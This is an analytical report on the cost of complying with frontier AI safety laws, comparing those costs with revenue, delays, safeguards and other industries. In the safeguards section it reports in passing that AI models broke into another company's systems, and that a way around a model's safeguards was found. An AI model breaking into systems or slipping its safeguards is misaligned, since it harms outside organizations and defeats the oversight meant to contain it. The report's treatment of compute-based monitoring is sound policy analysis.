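**Capital spending** is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Comparing compliance costs with it helps show whether a rule would noticeably slow construction, and supporters of regulation like this comparison because capital spending is so large. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined total of roughly $650 billion for the year, and they have since raised their plans. If eight developers each spent $8 million on compliance, their total would be 0.01% of that $650 billion.

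The comparison makes the rule's relative cost look too small. Amazon's share of the spending includes warehouses, and much of the rest pays for computers that other companies rent. Anthropic is one of those companies, so adding its compute bill to Amazon's capital spending counts some chips twice.

For a developer that rents computing capacity, commitments to suppliers are the nearest equivalent to capital spending. Anthropic's had reached $895.4 billion, according to Financial Express. Dividing one year's compliance cost by that sum gives 0.0009%, which is too low because the commitments run for up to ten years. Tom's Hardware spread the five largest deals over their terms and got an average of $103 billion a year, but even that figure is mostly for capacity that suppliers have not delivered yet.

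**Revenue** shows whether a company could pay for compliance out of its sales, and it allows comparisons between large and small companies. Legislators prefer it, partly because companies already report it. But the largest of the table's three revenue figures for Anthropic is almost fifteen times the smallest. California and New York use revenue from the previous calendar year, which was $4.6 billion for Anthropic. Annualized revenue makes a rule's cost look smallest, and it assumes that the latest quarter will repeat. It is far above what Anthropic has booked in any twelve months, but because the company is growing so fast, it may still be too low as a forecast.

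Revenue also depends on accounting choices. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud platform that keeps $20. A developer that reports gross revenue books $100, while one that reports net revenue books $80. The same compliance cost would therefore be a 25% larger share of revenue for the developer that reports net. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic is understood to use the gross method for some cloud sales and OpenAI the net method for some of its own.

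Comparing the cost with **profit** shows how much a rule takes from the owners, and companies that object to a rule have good reason to choose this comparison. It is close to useless for frontier developers. Anthropic, for example, had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), a German stock-market report, attributes $5 billion of the third quarter's net loss to a charge for computing hardware bought at a premium. The same quarter looks profitable with different adjustments. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which would be about $1.8 billion.

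Net profit is an even worse basis for comparison. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. These notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. They became more valuable because Anthropic did, and accounting rules require the company to record that increase as a loss.

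### Cost as a share of revenue

Booked revenue is the least bad choice for comparing developers of different sizes. It is harder to manipulate than the cost of a model, it exists for every company, and the American laws use it to decide who must comply.

| Yearly compliance cost | $500 million in revenue | $5 billion in revenue | $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: $0.5 million | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
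| Middle: $8 million | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| High: $63 million | 12.6% | 1.3% | 0.13% |

The middle case falls below 1% of revenue once a company sells more than $800 million a year, and the high case once it sells more than $6.3 billion. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, even the high case is only about 0.13%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to press reports cited in *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*, and Anthropic's was higher.

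The left-hand column should be read with more care, because it applies a large developer's workload to a small one. A company with $500 million in revenue might well release one frontier model a year instead of four. Its middle cost would then be about $3.3 million, or 0.7% of revenue, and its high cost without a resident audit team would be about $26 million, or 5%. Neither current law nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act would impose on a company of this size the combination of duties used to calculate the 12.6% figure.

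For companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the two states' thresholds remove most of the cost, but the EU's Act still applies. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and one model trained with more than 10^25 operations would spend 6% of its revenue on compliance in the middle case, if it needed as much testing as a larger company.

Revenue can be a misleading comparison for start-ups that spend heavily before they sell much. For a company that only just passes the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, the bill's compliance audit costs roughly 1% of revenue but only 0.15% of yearly spending on AI. The share of spending is a better guide to whether the company can afford the audit, since investors are paying for both the audit and the AI.

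Costs can look too small when they are compared with the revenue of a large group that owns the developer. Google's revenue comes mostly from advertising, and almost any compliance cost would be a tiny share of it. Group revenue is the right measure of whether Google can pay. The income expected from a particular model matters more for judging whether a rule would make Google drop that model, but Google doesn't publish this figure.

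### Public budgets and industry revenue

The cost of government oversight can be compared with revenue in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. The OpenAI figure comes from press reports. The total leaves out Google, Meta, Microsoft and other developers, so using it overstates oversight's share of industry revenue.

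| Yearly oversight budget | Amount | Share of the two companies' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's Department of Justice, estimate for a draft of SB 53 | $2 million | 0.002% |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 0.009% |
| UK AISI | About $80 million | 0.07% |
| Institute for Progress, "equipped" CAISI | $84 million | 0.08% |
| Federation of American Scientists, upper figure without set-up | $155 million | 0.14% |
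| 500 public audit staff | $227 million | 0.2% |

CAISI's $10 million budget has fallen quickly as a share of revenue. In 2024 it was 0.04% of Stein and colleagues' revenue figure for the whole American generative AI industry. It is now less than a quarter of that share, even when compared with the revenue of only two companies. The fall doesn't prove that CAISI is short of money, because its workload need not rise with developers' sales. A levy of about 0.2% of developers' revenue could pay for even the largest of these budgets.

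### What other industries spend

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic calculated the share of companies' wage bills that paid for work on regulation across the American economy from 2002 to 2014. They used records of the occupations in each workplace and descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. The average share was between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on how broadly they defined such work.

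Their narrower estimate is 1.34% of wages. The Future Society's figure for a model trained with 10^24 operations is also 1.34%, but that is a share of investment, so the match is a coincidence. A company that pays a fifth of its revenue in wages and spends 1.34% of those wages on compliance is spending about 0.27% of its revenue.

Comparing staff numbers is fairer. The middle case needs about nine people for internal evaluation and one for documentation. Anthropic had approximately 5,300 employees in September 2026, so ten people are about 0.2% of its staff. It would need around 70 people working on compliance to match the American average. But that average covers every kind of regulation, including tax, employment and workplace safety, and Anthropic has to comply with those in addition to frontier safety rules.

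Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic also found that the share varied with workplace size, peaking at around 500 employees. Smaller workplaces are exempt from many rules, and larger ones spread the fixed costs over more people. A developer near the $500 million threshold could be close to that peak. If it earned $1.4 million per employee, as Anthropic did in the year to September 2025, it would have about 360 staff. Testing and documenting one model a year would occupy about three of them, or 0.9%, for this one set of rules.

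Banks have far more regulation. In a survey of American community banks, Dahl, Meyer and Neely of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that banks with less than $100 million in assets spent 8.7% of their non-interest expenses (roughly, their running costs) on compliance. The share was 2.9% for banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. The banks estimated these shares themselves, and a careful bank would do some of the work anyway, such as checking whether borrowers can repay.

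Anthropic's revenue and operating losses imply running costs of about $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $46 billion at a yearly rate. The middle compliance cost is 0.02% of the yearly figure, and the high case is 0.14%. To match the 2.9% that larger community banks spend on compliance, Anthropic would have to spend about $1.3 billion a year, roughly twenty times the high case.

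## Costs the direct estimates leave out

The costs that most estimates leave out are hard to measure, but some are much larger than any that can be counted in staff hours. If a rule kept a successful model off the market for three months, a developer about the size of Anthropic could lose nearly $1.3 billion in revenue. Paperwork and audits are unlikely ever to cost a frontier developer $1.3 billion a year.

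### Delay

The cost of delay is the income or advantage a developer loses because a rule makes a model come out later. For income, the calculation has three parts:

**Cost of delay = extra income from the new model × length of delay × share lost for good**

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annualized revenue and a new model would add 10%. The model would bring in $5 billion a year, so a month's delay would put about $417 million at stake, 57 times the cost of the resident audit team priced above. The assumed revenue is close to Anthropic's, which had passed $47 billion annualized when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*.

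| Length of delay | 2% lost for good | 10% lost | 50% lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $2 million | $10 million | $48 million | $96 million |
| One month | $8 million | $42 million | $208 million | $417 million |
| Three months | $25 million | $125 million | $625 million | $1.25 billion |

If the developer permanently loses only 2% of the income at stake, a month's delay costs as much as a year of compliance in the middle case.

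Delaying a new model costs a developer only the extra income that model would have earned, because customers keep paying for older models while they wait. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) for Fable 5, twice the price of its Opus models, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Anthropic would therefore still have earned half as much from a customer who bought the same number of Opus tokens instead.

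A month's delay costs little if customers wait and the model stays on sale a month longer. The developer earns the same $5 billion a month late, which at 10% annual interest costs about $42 million. But if a rival's model or the developer's own next one makes this model obsolete on the same date regardless of the delay, the developer loses a full month's revenue, $417 million. The second case is probably more common at the frontier, where developers replace their best models within months. The loss can exceed $417 million if customers sign long contracts with a competitor during the delay.

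The cost of a delay also depends on who has to wait and at what stage. A developer loses less when a rule delays every developer than when it delays only that one, because customers have fewer competitors to switch to. A developer waiting to release a model can train the next one in the meantime, but a rule that stops training delays later models too.

Developers can plan around a fixed waiting period. The EU Code recommends four weeks of outside testing, so a developer that already allows three would wait one more week, which could cost it $96 million. It would lose nothing if it could send evaluators a nearly finished version a week earlier.

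Developers also delay models when no law requires it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company's own safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A legal waiting period that overlaps with a voluntary delay adds only the days that extend past that delay.

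### The federal restrictions of June 2026

Two government interventions in June 2026 give some evidence of what delay costs. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both, after Amazon's chief executive reportedly told officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not block foreign users in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Commerce let about 100 vetted American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

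Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a figure for its losses. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warns in its prospectus of "material revenue losses" from two government actions in February. The president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. On the June controls, Anthropic instead warns that similar measures could seriously harm its reputation.

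If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have added 10% to annualized revenue of $47 billion, 19 days without them put about $245 million of revenue at risk, or around 2% of the $11.56 billion that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports for the second quarter. The 10% is a guess, because the models had been on sale for only three days when the order came.

The estimate can't be confirmed from Anthropic's accounts, because a loss of a few hundred million dollars would be impossible to separate from other effects on revenue. Revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, to $16.96 billion. Zvi considered this slow by Anthropic's standards and blamed unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI and problems with Fable's data-retention terms.

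FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared its predictions from before and after the order. Its median forecast of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. Its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late that May fell from 88% to 78%, and the low end of its forecast for Anthropic's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. After Commerce withdrew the order, the low end recovered to about $720 billion. These are forecasts, not measured losses, but they suggest that investors had more to fear from a long or repeated ban than from three weeks of lost sales. Anthropic went public in November, about four weeks earlier than the median forecast made during the ban.

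Within a day, a Chinese rival, Zhipu, tried to benefit by announcing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and telling international customers that they couldn't rely on American models. Its shares closed 33% higher the following Monday, according to *Investor and Informant* (aicentral, 2026). Investors evidently expected some customers to switch, but the rise doesn't measure how many did.

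In the second case, the White House asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of vetted American organizations. OpenAI had not planned any restriction, so the request probably reduced its sales, but no figure for the loss seems to be public.

Customers can also lose money, which a formula based on the developer's income misses. The legal technology company Legion LegalTech sued the government over the Anthropic order, claiming "existential" harm to its developers in Canada. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) feared that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could cost it billions.

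Both interventions are poor guides to the cost of a safety law. Commerce removed a product customers were already using, and at first nobody knew what Anthropic had to do to restore it. White House officials told WIRED they wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. A law with a published test and a deadline would avoid much of that uncertainty. Representative Trahan drew this conclusion and cited the episode in arguing that Congress should set standards.

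### Safeguards

The most widely repeated figure for the cost of safeguards is that OpenAI uses 20% of its computing power to monitor its own systems. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* makes a similar claim in its headline, that AI companies devote 20% of their resources to the problem, but explains the figure correctly in its text.

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. At the time, the monitoring covered reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by the more capable Astra. OpenAI said this share varied a great deal between kinds of work. It did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next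 Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The missing share determines the bill. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute before adding any monitoring, the cost would be:

| Share of compute that the developer monitors | Cost of monitoring | Addition to total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 million | 2% |
| 30% | $600 million | 6% |
| 50% | $1 billion | 10% |

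OpenAI's share has probably risen since August. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it also monitors all tool use by customers of that model, at "significant compute cost", so its monitoring costs now grow with sales as well as research.

Hardly any of this spending counts as a cost of regulation so far. No law required OpenAI to expand its monitoring, which it did after its models attacked Hugging Face and it found that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. But California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework, so a company that has promised monitoring in its framework may find it hard to stop. If the developer in the middle row would otherwise have had a 10% chance of dropping its monitoring in a given year, the law's expected cost that year would be $60 million, nearly as much as the high case for all paperwork, testing and audits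 together.

The explicit monitoring duty that OpenAI wants California to adopt would cost OpenAI little, because it already does much of this monitoring, while a rival without such a system would pay the full cost. The companies' existing practices do differ. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, days before OpenAI announced its pause, had argued that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

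Security is even harder to price. OpenAI says that isolating its research systems from the internet and from one another brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give an amount. As with monitoring, it did the work for its own reasons, and it has ample reason to do so because its models have broken into another company's systems.

Some safeguards reduce a company's sales. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to The Indian Express. Revenue for the period was about $33.3 billion, so that share was about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them. A law that required faster checks could reduce that income, though Anthropic expects the share to fall anyway as its own enforcement improves.

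### Complying with several laws at once

A company that must follow the rules of California, New York and the EU can reuse much of its work. The part it must redo for each law is mostly the final step of fitting the work to that law's definitions and deadlines.

| Duty | What one piece of work can cover | What the company must do separately |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Most of the text for all three | Add New York's extra detail and the EU Code's security goal |
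| Report on a new model | The same test results and description | Publish a report for the states; send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office before release |
| Risks from internal use | One quarterly summary for both states | File it twice |
| Serious incident | One investigation | Apply each definition, meet each deadline and file each report |
| Outside evaluation | One evaluation, if it meets the EU Code's standard | Nothing for the states, which don't require one |

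Incident reports involve the most repetition. Suppose a company must report one incident under three laws, and the investigation takes 300 hours and each filing another 20. The total is 360 hours, or $108,000 at the in-house rate of $300. Costing each law separately and adding the results would count the investigation three times and give 960 hours, or $288,000. The company can run a single process that meets the shortest deadline, which is 24 hours in both states if death or serious injury is imminent.

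Officials in different states can apply similar laws differently. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a compute threshold leaves open, including whether to count failed training runs and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose two states set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and a developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 to train a model and another 0.2 × 10^26 to generate its data. A state that counts both would cover the model, but a state that counts only training would not. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by basing coverage on a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute.

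Under current state laws, this disagreement would cost little. A large developer unsure whether it had to publish a transparency report could publish one anyway for $12,000 to $30,000, which may be less than the cost of a legal opinion on the question. The disagreement would cost more if the same threshold triggered a compulsory audit.

Dealing with an unfamiliar regulator can cost more than filling in an extra form. In *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, Wu and Liu (2023) describe how their self-driving vehicle company, PerceptIn, set aside 20 working days for approval in a European city. It took 400, and the cost rose from $10,000 to $200,000, because each technical answer led to more questions. They put the average compliance cost of a project at $344,000, more than twice its research cost. That average appears to include marketing in Japan that may also have attracted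 customers. PerceptIn also needed permission to operate on public streets, whereas no state requires permission to release a frontier model. Compliance costs could still overrun in the EU, where the AI Office can ask follow-up questions.

A single federal law could remove the repetition, but it might not be cheaper. The discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have blocked state laws on frontier model development for three years. That could have saved a large developer at most about $830,000 a year in state paperwork and charges from New York, but the draft's compulsory audits would have cost closer to the $7.3 million estimated for a resident team.

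### Smaller and open-weight developers

Writing a safety framework takes about as long for a small company as for a large one, so the cost is a larger share of the small company's revenue. Wu and Liu illustrate this with a simulated start-up that has $2 million in revenue and $200,000 in fixed compliance costs. If the fixed costs triple, the extra $400,000 is 20% of the start-up's revenue, and its operating margin drops from 13% to −7%. For a company ten times larger, the same increase is 2% of revenue, and the margin falls from 22% to 20%. The inputs are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any fixed cost.

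Neither company could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, because the final run alone would cost about $140 million. That cost keeps very small firms outside the state laws for now, though it will fall as computing gets cheaper. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts most other firms from the heavier duties.

The $500 million revenue threshold works fairly well under the present laws, because few companies would turn away customers to stay below it. A developer with one covered model and revenue slightly above the threshold would need roughly 1,450 to 2,130 more staff hours in its first year than one slightly below it, not counting the model report and incident readiness that both need. At $300 an hour, the extra time would cost $435,000 to $639,000. An equal share of the cost of New York's office would add $250,000 to $400,000, bringing the total to between $0.7 million and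 $1 million, or 0.1% to 0.2% of revenue.

A compulsory audit at the same threshold, however, would give a company a real reason to postpone growth, or to move some of the business into a separate company if the law doesn't count affiliates. A resident audit team costs 1.5% of $500 million in revenue, or about 15% of profit at a 10% operating margin. The company would need another $73 million in sales to earn as much as it did just below the threshold. Lawmakers can reduce the jump in cost by adding duties in stages, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act does.

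Revenue is also a weak guide to danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train a very capable model and still avoid most of the state duties. A start-up that grew from $300 million in revenue in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. The lag gives a growing company time to hire staff, but leaves the public with less information about it when its models may be improving fastest.

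Open-weight developers can't monitor what people do with a model they have given away. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, campaigned against the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version required developers to report unauthorized use of a model's weights within 72 hours, which the group called infeasible once the weights are public. The bill also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs if their computing cost more than $5 million.

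The final law resolves part of this complaint because it defines incidents more narrowly and uses California's thresholds. Theft of weights is hardly an issue for a developer that has already published them. The objection would apply again if a law required developers to monitor all use. Open-weight developers could not comply however much they spent, so the cost would be the value of the open models they stopped releasing, which an estimate based on staff hours would leave out.

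### What automation could save

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that some compliance costs should fall as AI improves. They expect AI systems to test other models, watch for incidents, draft and file reports, train employees and correspond with regulators. If they are right, an estimate based on today's staff hours would be too high for later years.

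Using AI for compliance work might save only a modest amount on one model. In the middle case, internal evaluation and documentation cost about $1.5 million of the $3 million total. Halving the staff time for both would save $771,000, or about a quarter of the total, before paying for the AI. AI can also save time without saving much money, as it did in METR's Hugging Face investigation. Monitoring is one of the most expensive safeguards even though it is already almost entirely automated.

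Automation could save more by shortening delays. If AI cut testing from four weeks to two, the developer in the earlier example would have $192 million less at stake. But as O'Keefe and Frazier point out, AI can't shorten a waiting period that the law fixes in days. It also can't do work that the law reserves for people, or guard a data centre. In automated tests, the AI doing the checking may also share the faults of the model it checks.

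To keep costs down, O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a ban on unauthorized exports of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. The ban would start a month after the Commerce Secretary found that a tool could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with error rates of 1% or less.

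This would protect small firms better than a revenue threshold, because it limits the cost itself. But a model capable of helping someone make a pathogen could arrive before the tool that detects it, and the rule would not yet apply. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this risk and also expect difficulty writing a trigger that predicts what companies will really pay.

### The benefits missing from a cost estimate

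Even a complete cost estimate doesn't show whether a rule is worthwhile, because it leaves out the harm the rule prevents. Spending $60 million on a rule that prevents nothing is a waste, but a rule that makes a catastrophe much less likely could be worth $2 billion.

Dividing the yearly cost of the rules by the cost of a disaster gives the reduction in the disaster's yearly probability needed to justify them. Eight developers at the middle cost of $8 million each, plus $84 million for the "equipped" version of CAISI, come to $148 million a year. For a disaster costing $100 billion, the rules would have to lower the yearly probability by about 0.15 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.85%. If the rules also delayed one model from each developer by a month, costing each $208 million, the total would be about $1.8 billion. The necessary reduction would then be 1.8 percentage points,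 so preventing that disaster alone could not justify the cost if its yearly probability were only 1%.

The second figure is probably too high for society as a whole. When a customer moves to a rival, the rival earns the income the developer loses, so society loses only what the customer misses by using a worse model or waiting for a better one. The probabilities are much less certain than the costs, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened and nobody knows how far a published framework or an audit would reduce the chance of one.

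## Checking an estimate: common errors and how they show

Cost figures quoted in hearings and newspapers usually appear without the inputs used to calculate them. At least two widely available figures on AI regulation are wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a reader can catch both errors by redoing a multiplication with the original numbers.

### The 17% and €400,000 claims

Since 2021, people have claimed that the EU's AI Act adds 17% to the cost of AI and that it costs a company €400,000 per system. Both numbers go back to research that the European Commission paid for while drafting the law. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated what a company would spend to meet five requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering training data, records, information for users, human oversight, and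 accuracy and robustness. It assumed an average custom-built system that cost €170,000 to develop.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 343 hours of staff time at €32 | €10,977 |
| One-fifth of an additional employee | €12,800 |
| Security testing | €5,000 |
| Additional data | €500 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total, 17.2% of €170,000, applies to a company that does not already meet any of the requirements. After allowing for existing practice and for learning over time, Renda and colleagues lowered the 2025 figure to €18,629, or 11%. They also assumed that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk. On those assumptions, the rules would add about 1.1% to AI spending as a whole.

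Other publications dropped the qualifications almost at once. DataGuidance's April 2021 summary, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, called the figure a share of "total AI investment costs". A paper from the Center for Data Innovation then applied 17% to all AI spending. Three of the original researchers, Laurer, Renda and Yeung, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study. They pointed out that the law regulates particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place.

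Even after the correction, 17% isn't a reliable figure for high-risk systems. Most of the experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling staff pay would raise the share to 31%, if the system still cost €170,000 to develop. Outside certification, where a company needed it, would add €16,800 to €23,000. Renda and colleagues also left out the cost of consultants and outside lawyers.

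The percentage is not meaningful for a frontier model. The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models; negotiators added those later. The method also counts every $200,000 (€170,000) of development cost as another system. A $140 million training run would therefore count as 700 systems and need 700 security tests and about 276 full-time staff. That would cost $24 million a year, eight times the middle case given above for one model.

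Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release for the Center for Data Innovation's paper, that a typical small or mid-sized company deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS thinks he added the study's €330,000, the top of the range for setting up a new quality management system, to its €71,400 for maintaining the system for a year. The Future Society took its figure for quality management from the same range.

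Adding a one-off cost to a yearly one gives a reasonable upper estimate of what a company starting from nothing would spend in the first year. One quality management system can serve many products, so the sum is not a cost per AI system. A company that kept its quality management system for five years would spend €687,000 in total. That is more than the claim suggests if the company has one AI system, but if it has ten, the cost is less than €14,000 per system per year. As worded, Mueller's claim also covers companies that deploy an AI system, although the proposal required quality management only from providers.

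Whether to count the cost of quality management depends on whether companies would have it without the regulation. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left it out of the official assessment because they thought most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system, so including it would be "misleading". Renda and colleagues, however, expected even companies with such a system to pay for upgrading it, and experts told them that many software companies were setting one up for the first time to comply with medical device rules.

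The European Commission's cost table puts the one-off cost of meeting the main requirements for one application at €6,000 to €7,000. Other figures given as "the cost per system" are €29,000 and €400,000. Each figure covers different work, so people can't settle which is right without first stating which duties they are counting.

### California's estimate for ordinary businesses

An estimate can also be reasonable for the firms it covers and useless for others. California commissioned an economic assessment of its 2024–25 privacy rules, which require some businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data and to let consumers opt out of automated decisions. According to Rinehart, the state's economists estimated that a first risk assessment would cost each business $6,768, based on 120 hours of work at an average wage of $56.40. The privacy law covered 52,326 businesses, but the economists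 didn't know how many would need a risk assessment, so they tried three possible shares.

| Share of businesses | Number | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $89 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $177 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $354 million |
| Average of the three | | $207 million |

They then used the average as the first-year cost and assumed that later years would cost 15% to 30% as much. Averaging the three scenarios amounts to assuming, without a stated reason, that 58% of businesses must comply. Rinehart rightly objects to this. He prefers to count all 52,326 businesses, which raises the first-year cost by 71%. But the rule applies only to businesses whose data processing poses a significant risk, so he replaces an arbitrary share with the highest possible one. He also tried a contractor's rate of $148 an hour, which brings the cost to $17,760 per business.

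His ten-year totals contain a much larger error. Using the state's numbers, he puts the present value of the risk assessment costs at $4 billion to $7 billion. With his discount rate of 2%, those numbers give about $0.45 billion to $0.7 billion. Even if every year cost as much as the first, the total would be $2.1 billion, and the later years cost only $31 million to $62 million each. His totals for automated decisions are also about ten times what the inputs give, so the likely cause is a misplaced decimal point. His preferred estimate for risk assessments, $8 billion to $12 billion, should be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion.

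Even the corrected figures don't apply to frontier developers. In the staff-time estimate above, a large developer's first year of paperwork for California and New York costs $513,000 to $804,000, which is 76 to 119 times the $6,768 for an ordinary business. But only five to eight developers have to do that work, so together they would spend $2.6 million to $6.4 million, a small fraction of California's $207 million total. Using that total for frontier safety rules would greatly overstate the combined cost, and using the figure per business would understate each developer's cost just as badly.

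### Errors in official hour counts

An official estimate may not have been checked. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) examined 200 official estimates of paperwork, the 50 largest at each of four federal agencies. In 76 of them, the agency gave hours but no dollar cost, as the Commerce Department later did for its AI reporting rule. Of the 119 estimates that put a dollar value on employees' time, only 35 included benefits such as insurance and pensions. For one set of food assistance forms, adding benefits at 33% of wages would have raised the estimated cost of state employees' time from $356 million to $474 million.

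Arithmetic errors made some estimates too high and others too low. Besides the errors of $270 million and 12 million hours that Rinehart cites, GAO found that the Department of Transportation had used 170 seconds instead of 200 for one step in its estimate for vehicle inspections. This made the nationwide total too low by about 450,000 hours a year.

Dividing an estimate's cost by its hours can reveal some mistakes. The American Action Forum, a think tank, describes a revised estimate for health insurance disclosures in which the hours fell to 431,000 while the cost rose to $1.7 trillion, or about $4 million an hour. For frontier developers, most staff and legal work should cost between about $200 and $1,200 an hour, so a figure far outside that range needs an explanation.

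Other errors come from misunderstanding the work involved. The Food and Drug Administration first assumed that a pharmacist needed five seconds to give a patient a medication guide. It raised this to three minutes after a distributor pointed out that the pharmacist might have to print the guide first. The Department of Agriculture raised one estimate for organic food labels from one hour to ten, the low end of the 10 to 60 hours estimated by the trade association that complained.

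Public comments rarely lead to corrections like these. Of 161 estimates GAO reviewed, each open for comment for 60 days, only ten drew a comment about the burden. Two of those comments led the agency to raise its figure. Some transport officials assumed that an estimate was accurate if nobody objected, but a lack of objections is weak evidence when hardly anyone reads the notice. A rule for a handful of frontier developers would probably get closer attention, but mostly from companies with a reason to want a higher estimate.

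GAO checked whether the estimates added up and matched one another, but it did not measure how long people took to fill in the forms. An estimate can be arithmetically correct and still rely on a bad guess about the hours.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Rinehart inferred from language models' answers that officials tend to underestimate costs. Studies comparing forecasts with actual costs suggest that, if anything, officials tend to overestimate them. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined 28 rules, mostly on pollution and safety at work. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 and too low for three.

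Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rules achieved less than officials had expected. For the two main federal agencies in the sample, forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. An earlier version, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), gives the example of a 1976 standard for coke ovens, on which industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. A frontier safety law could also cost less than forecast if developers do not fully comply.

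New inventions explain some of the other gaps. When American officials estimated the cost of phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial process for making the refrigerant that most new cars were using a few years later. Harrington and colleagues also suspect that agencies often soften a rule just before adopting it and don't update the estimate. Rinehart's estimate for the RAISE Act probably went out of date in much the same way.

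Simply counting the forecasts that were too high can mislead, as Simpson (2011), an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* Suppose nine of ten rules cost $50 million each and the other costs $550 million. A forecast of $100 million for every rule would be exactly right on average, yet too high for nine of the ten.

Averaging the ratio of forecast to outcome has a similar flaw. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the best forecast is $100 million. The ratio will be 2 or 0.67. These average 1.33, so a fair forecast looks a third too high. Simpson used a test that avoids both problems on the 18 usable pairs of figures he could find, and could not show that officials' forecasts were biased. He was more worried about how inaccurate they were. He also describes a 2005 review by the White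 House budget office of 40 comparable rules, in which 16 forecasts were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right.

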